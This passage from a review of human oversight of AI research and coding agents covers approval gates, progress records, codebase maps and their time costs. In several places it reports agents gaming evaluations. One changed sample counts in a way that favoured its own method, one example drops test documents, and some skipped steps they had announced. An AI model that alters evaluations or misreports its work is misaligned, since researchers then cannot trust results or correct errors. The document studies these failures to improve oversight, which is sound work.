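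Tian, Lu and colleagues (2026) used rules of this kind throughout the machine-learning project they describe in *LoopTitan*. They investigated whether a language model benefits from running some of its layers twice, and had agents write the code and run the experiments. Before each study, the researchers wrote or approved a specification that listed the models to compare, the only ways the models could differ, the criteria for an answer, and a budget of computing time.

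Agents worked freely within the specification but had to stop for the researchers to make four decisions: whether to approve new work or a change to the plan, whether to merge a change into the shared code, whether to launch runs that would exceed the budget, and whether a study was finished. The researchers could delegate these decisions, but an agent could never merge a change to the configurations, data or evaluation by itself. Under these rules, a person would have had to approve the commit that removed 300 test documents.

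An agent that needed a decision had to present its evidence, at most three options and a recommendation. This makes decisions quick, but the researcher depends on the agent to describe the problem well. If the agent had asked whether it could skip the documents that caused the memory error, she might have agreed without thinking about yesterday's score.

The project's record covers 12 studies and 482 runs over 36 days, or about 13 runs a day. It includes 31 runs that failed or were stopped, which often go unrecorded. A separate program checks each run against the specification, using the configuration and commit that the run recorded, along with hashes of the data and software. It never relies on an agent's report. (A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so a changed file gives a different hash.) Agents must stop any run that breaks the plan and tell the researchers about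 differences that the plan doesn't mention.

LoopTitan is closer than most of the evidence to how a researcher works with agents, because it was a real project with hundreds of training runs. But its record doesn't show how well people understood the project when they made their decisions, and there was no similar project without gates to compare it with. It is good evidence that a team can work this way for five weeks, but it provides no evidence about awareness or recovery.

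### Written records

When a session ends or a conversation grows too long, agents lose whatever they haven't saved to a file, so they need written records. A person can read the same file to find out what happened.

*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a progress file from a project at Anthropic in which Claude spent several days writing a program that predicts the statistical properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. Claude used the file to record the current status, completed tasks, known limitations, and tables of the program's accuracy at different stages. It also recorded which approaches had failed and why, so that later sessions wouldn't try them again. A typical entry about a failed approach gives the method Claude tried, the reason it didn't suit the equations, and the method that replaced it.

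Mishra-Sharma wasn't an expert in this kind of program, but he learned "a surprising amount" about it by following the commits and looking up what he didn't recognise. This suggests that a supervisor can learn from a record as well as check it, though it is one person's impression and he didn't test what he had learned. He sometimes followed the commits on his phone while waiting for coffee, so he was reading them as they arrived rather than catching up on several days' work at once.

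Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Researcher*, give agents stricter instructions. The agent has to write up every experiment in a report with seven fields and make one commit for each experiment, with its number and main result in the message. If an agent had followed this format for the change that removed the long documents, a useful entry would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
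|---|---|
| Goal | Stop the evaluation from running out of memory |
| Hypothesis | Only the longest documents cause the error |
| Method | Skip documents above a certain length |
| Implementation | The evaluation script, with the lines changed |
| Results | The error is gone; the script now scores 700 of the 1,000 documents |
| Analysis | New scores are not comparable with the earlier 71% |
| Next steps | Process long documents in pieces and score all 1,000 |

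Nearly all the value for the researcher is in the results and analysis. She would learn from the other fields that the agent had fixed an error, but she could also have learned that from its commit message.

The agent also keeps a task file of open questions, unverified claims and postponed work. A researcher returning after a night away may do better to start with this file than with the report, because it shows which of the agents' reported findings she shouldn't rely on yet.

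The agent writes both files, so they can contain the same misunderstandings as its summaries. The agent in the example could have filled in the analysis field properly only if it had realised that the scores were no longer comparable.

Zimmer and colleagues wrote each rule after seeing an agent do something wrong. In one case very close to the invented example, an agent changed the number of samples in an evaluation to "speed up evaluation", which happened to improve the scores and gave its method an unfair advantage over the others. Agents also announced steps and then skipped them. In a project with more than 40 experiments, the agent called its new method by different names in two of its charts, which could mislead someone trying to catch up.

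The instructions now forbid agents to change an evaluation, but agents can fail to follow instructions, as Claude Code did when it missed two check-ins in the Hedwig test. It is safer to have software record facts that don't require judgement, such as the number of documents scored, and leave the agent to explain its reasons. LoopTitan's checker works on this principle. Someone still has to decide in advance which facts to record.

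Zimmer and colleagues present case studies of what agents achieved under their rules, including a session of more than 20 hours without human help. They didn't compare researchers who had these records with researchers who had ordinary logs. The evidence for written records therefore comes from the experience of people who use them. Nobody in these projects measured researchers' awareness of the project or their recovery after losing track of it.

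### Views of the work

A researcher who reads 40 entries in order may still not see how the changes fit together. Several groups have built displays to help with this, including Suh and colleagues, who built Atlas. These groups have tested their tools on people more often than the builders of gates and record formats have.

**Vibe-GUIDE** draws a codebase as a graph. Each box is a part of the program with a particular job, and labelled arrows show how the parts depend on each other. When the agent changes something, the graph marks the parts affected. Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues tested it in *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) by randomly dividing 16 developers into two groups. Both groups used the same agent to make three changes to an existing program, each building on the one before, but only one group had the graph. The developers then answered questions about the program and could look at the code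 and their usual display while answering.

| Median result | With the graph | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the features they had added (out of 16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Points for relationships between parts (out of 18) | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Points for exact locations in the code (out of 5) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Extra time on the later tasks compared with the first | 0.4 minutes | 4.5 minutes |

The graph made almost no difference to the main score. Chou and colleagues report differences as Cliff's delta, the chance that a random person from the graph group scored higher than a random person from the other group, minus the chance of the reverse. For the main score it was 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.49 to 0.53), so the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect in either direction.

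The graph group seemed to know more about how the parts were related, and the chat group more about where things were, but both differences are uncertain, with confidence intervals that include zero. If they are real, the graph group had the more useful knowledge, because a researcher can search for a line of code but can't easily search for how several files work together.

The clearest difference was that people without the graph slowed down as the program changed, while people with it did not (delta −0.80, interval −0.95 to −0.37). Chou and colleagues suggest that the graph helped people carry their understanding from one task to the next. They had not planned this comparison of pace and had examined many other measures, so they think a later experiment should confirm the result.

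A display can't help much if people can finish the work without understanding it. All 48 attempts at the tasks passed their tests, but the typical developer in either group got less than 40% of the marks for understanding. Developers in both groups said they had pasted the task description straight into the agent, and all eight people with the graph said they had accepted at least some changes without really checking them.

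**Rasoi** also maps a codebase, but focuses on changes. After an agent edits the code, Rasoi colours the parts and connections that the agent added, modified or removed. In *Rasoi*, Sahni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 12 developers use the tool for a week on their own projects, including several in machine learning. Ten felt more confident in their understanding of the system, but only two trusted the agent more. That combination is good for oversight if the confidence is justified, but Sahni and colleagues didn't test the developers' understanding or include a comparison group.

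The individual cases are more informative than the ratings. One developer, who was extending a program that evaluates machine-learning models, saw from the map that the agent had not updated the loading and evaluation scripts. This explained why training seemed to work but the results had barely improved. Another had asked an agent to divide a program into cleaner modules and became suspicious because the map showed no new ones. The agent had broken the program. A third discovered that an agent had removed a warning sound while making an app "more robust". Someone who returned to a project after time away used the map to work out how its parts connected.

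These developers noticed real faults in their own work, which is a more direct measure of recovery than a confidence rating. But an ordinary diff might have revealed the same faults, and nobody counted the ones the developers missed. The map also shows where a change happened more clearly than what the change means. In the invented overnight example, it would probably have marked the evaluation script as modified, but the researcher would still have had to open the script to learn that 300 documents were missing.

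Eight of the 12 found Rasoi most useful at particular moments, such as after a large change. A tool used this way suits a researcher who checks her project in the morning better than a display she has to watch all night.

**AgentGUI** shows what agents are doing. It draws each agent as a worker at a desk in a cartoon office, and the user can open a desk to see the agent's actions, files and use of time, or send a message to interrupt the agent. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) compared the tool with an ordinary dashboard. Eight people answered questions about the logs of two research tasks: training an image classifier, and improving the instructions for a model that answers medical questions. Each person used AgentGUI for one task and the dashboard for the other.

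People took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, so AgentGUI saved about 13 minutes on each log of 14 or 15 questions. They also got 93% of answers right instead of 80%, though part of that gap comes from one person who scored 50% with the dashboard. Both differences were statistically significant.

The experiment tested how well people could look things up. They had the logs in front of them, and the quiz included directions to the relevant information. They could find the facts of level 1 faster, but a researcher who doesn't suspect the evaluation wouldn't know to ask how many documents it scored. The agents had also finished before anyone read their logs, so the experiment provides little evidence about the live view. Zhao and colleagues say that experiments in which people steer agents as they work would be an important next step.

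### Keeping a hand in

A researcher can also do part of the work herself. The evidence about understanding is stronger for this method because Balepur and colleagues in effect ran a controlled test of it, in which students who wrote most of their own code understood it better. They also found that the quality of a student's website added almost no information about how well the student understood it, once they accounted for the student's background and which system the student had used.

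The students who wrote their own code gained this understanding, but they took longer, produced less accurate websites, and sent about twice as many prompts (11.6 on average, compared with 5.8). Students still preferred the agent, even though they said they understood its code less well. A researcher who decides how much to delegate by preference may therefore delegate more than is good for her understanding. Neither this experiment nor Oertel and colleagues' tested the arrangement she would probably choose, which is to write one important script herself and have agents write the rest.

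Careful checking might be enough, without any writing. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), a 15-person Copilot experiment that Oertel and colleagues cite, found that people who actively verified the code understood more of it. But participants chose how much to verify, and those who already understood the code may have found it easier to check.

A code editor can force people to think about a change before they accept it. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) describes an editor for novice programmers that blocks the AI's edits until the user explains the causal logic of the code. An answer that describes only what appears on the screen doesn't pass.

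In the invented example, the researcher could correctly explain that the commit skips documents too long to fit in memory and still not think about how this affects the scores. A question about consequences, such as whether the next score will be comparable with the last one, would be more likely to expose the problem than a question about how the commit works.

Predicting results is a way to take part that takes less effort. In 11 of LoopTitan's 12 studies, the team registered predictions before seeing the results. In one, it made five predictions about a setting that scales the output of some layers. Three were right, one was partly right and one was wrong, and all five are still in the public record. If the researcher in the example had written down that she expected 72% or 73%, a result of 78% would have stood out. She would also have practised level 3 of situation awareness, which is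 easy to neglect when agents choose the next experiment.

A correct prediction doesn't prove that she understands the project. One of LoopTitan's successful predictions was that the setting would reduce a model's error by more than 2 units. The reduction was 4.0 with the first random seed, but the average over three seeds was 1.4, which could have been due to chance. Tian and colleagues used predictions to make their conclusions more reliable and didn't test whether making predictions helps people keep track.

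### What the methods cost

Every method takes back some of the time that delegation saved. How much it takes depends mainly on how narrowly the researcher applies it.

Suppose she requires approval only for changes to the evaluation, and four of the night's 64 commits do this. If each decision takes 10 minutes, including the time to remember what the agent was doing, she spends 40 minutes on approvals, compared with 272 minutes to read everything. An agent that stops for approval at eleven at night has to wait until nine the next morning. If all the agents stopped, they would make about 43 fewer commits, so she needs to leave them other work that doesn't depend on her answer.

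The agents write the records, but the researcher has to read them. If each entry takes 2 minutes to read, the entries for 40 runs take 80 minutes. A graph or map may shorten this, but she will still need to read the diff for any change that looks important.

Doing part of the work by hand becomes more expensive as agents get faster. If she takes *k* times as long as an agent and does a fraction *f* of the work herself, one piece after another, the project takes

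(1 − *f*) + *fk*

times as long as it would with full delegation. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people took about 1.7 times as long to write a program alone as with a chat model. At that ratio, doing a tenth of the work by hand adds only 7% to the total. If an agent is ten times as fast as she is, the same tenth adds 90%. She can afford to write the evaluation script, but probably not a tenth of everything.

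Whether these methods are worthwhile depends on how much damage they prevent. Suppose a misleading change gets through one night in twenty and wastes a 40-hour week. The average loss is 2,400/20 = 120 minutes a night. Spending 272 minutes a night reading everything would take more time than it saved, even if it caught every such change. A 40-minute gate would have to prevent at least a third of them to save as much time as it takes.

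The one night in twenty is an assumption, which a researcher could replace with a figure from her own experience. The third, the share of faults that a method prevents, is harder to check. The developers in Sahni and colleagues' study caught several faults, but nobody knows how many they missed. Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig's questions with a language model's opinion, not with faults in the code. To measure the share, someone would have to plant faults in agents' work and count how many of them people catch with and without the method.
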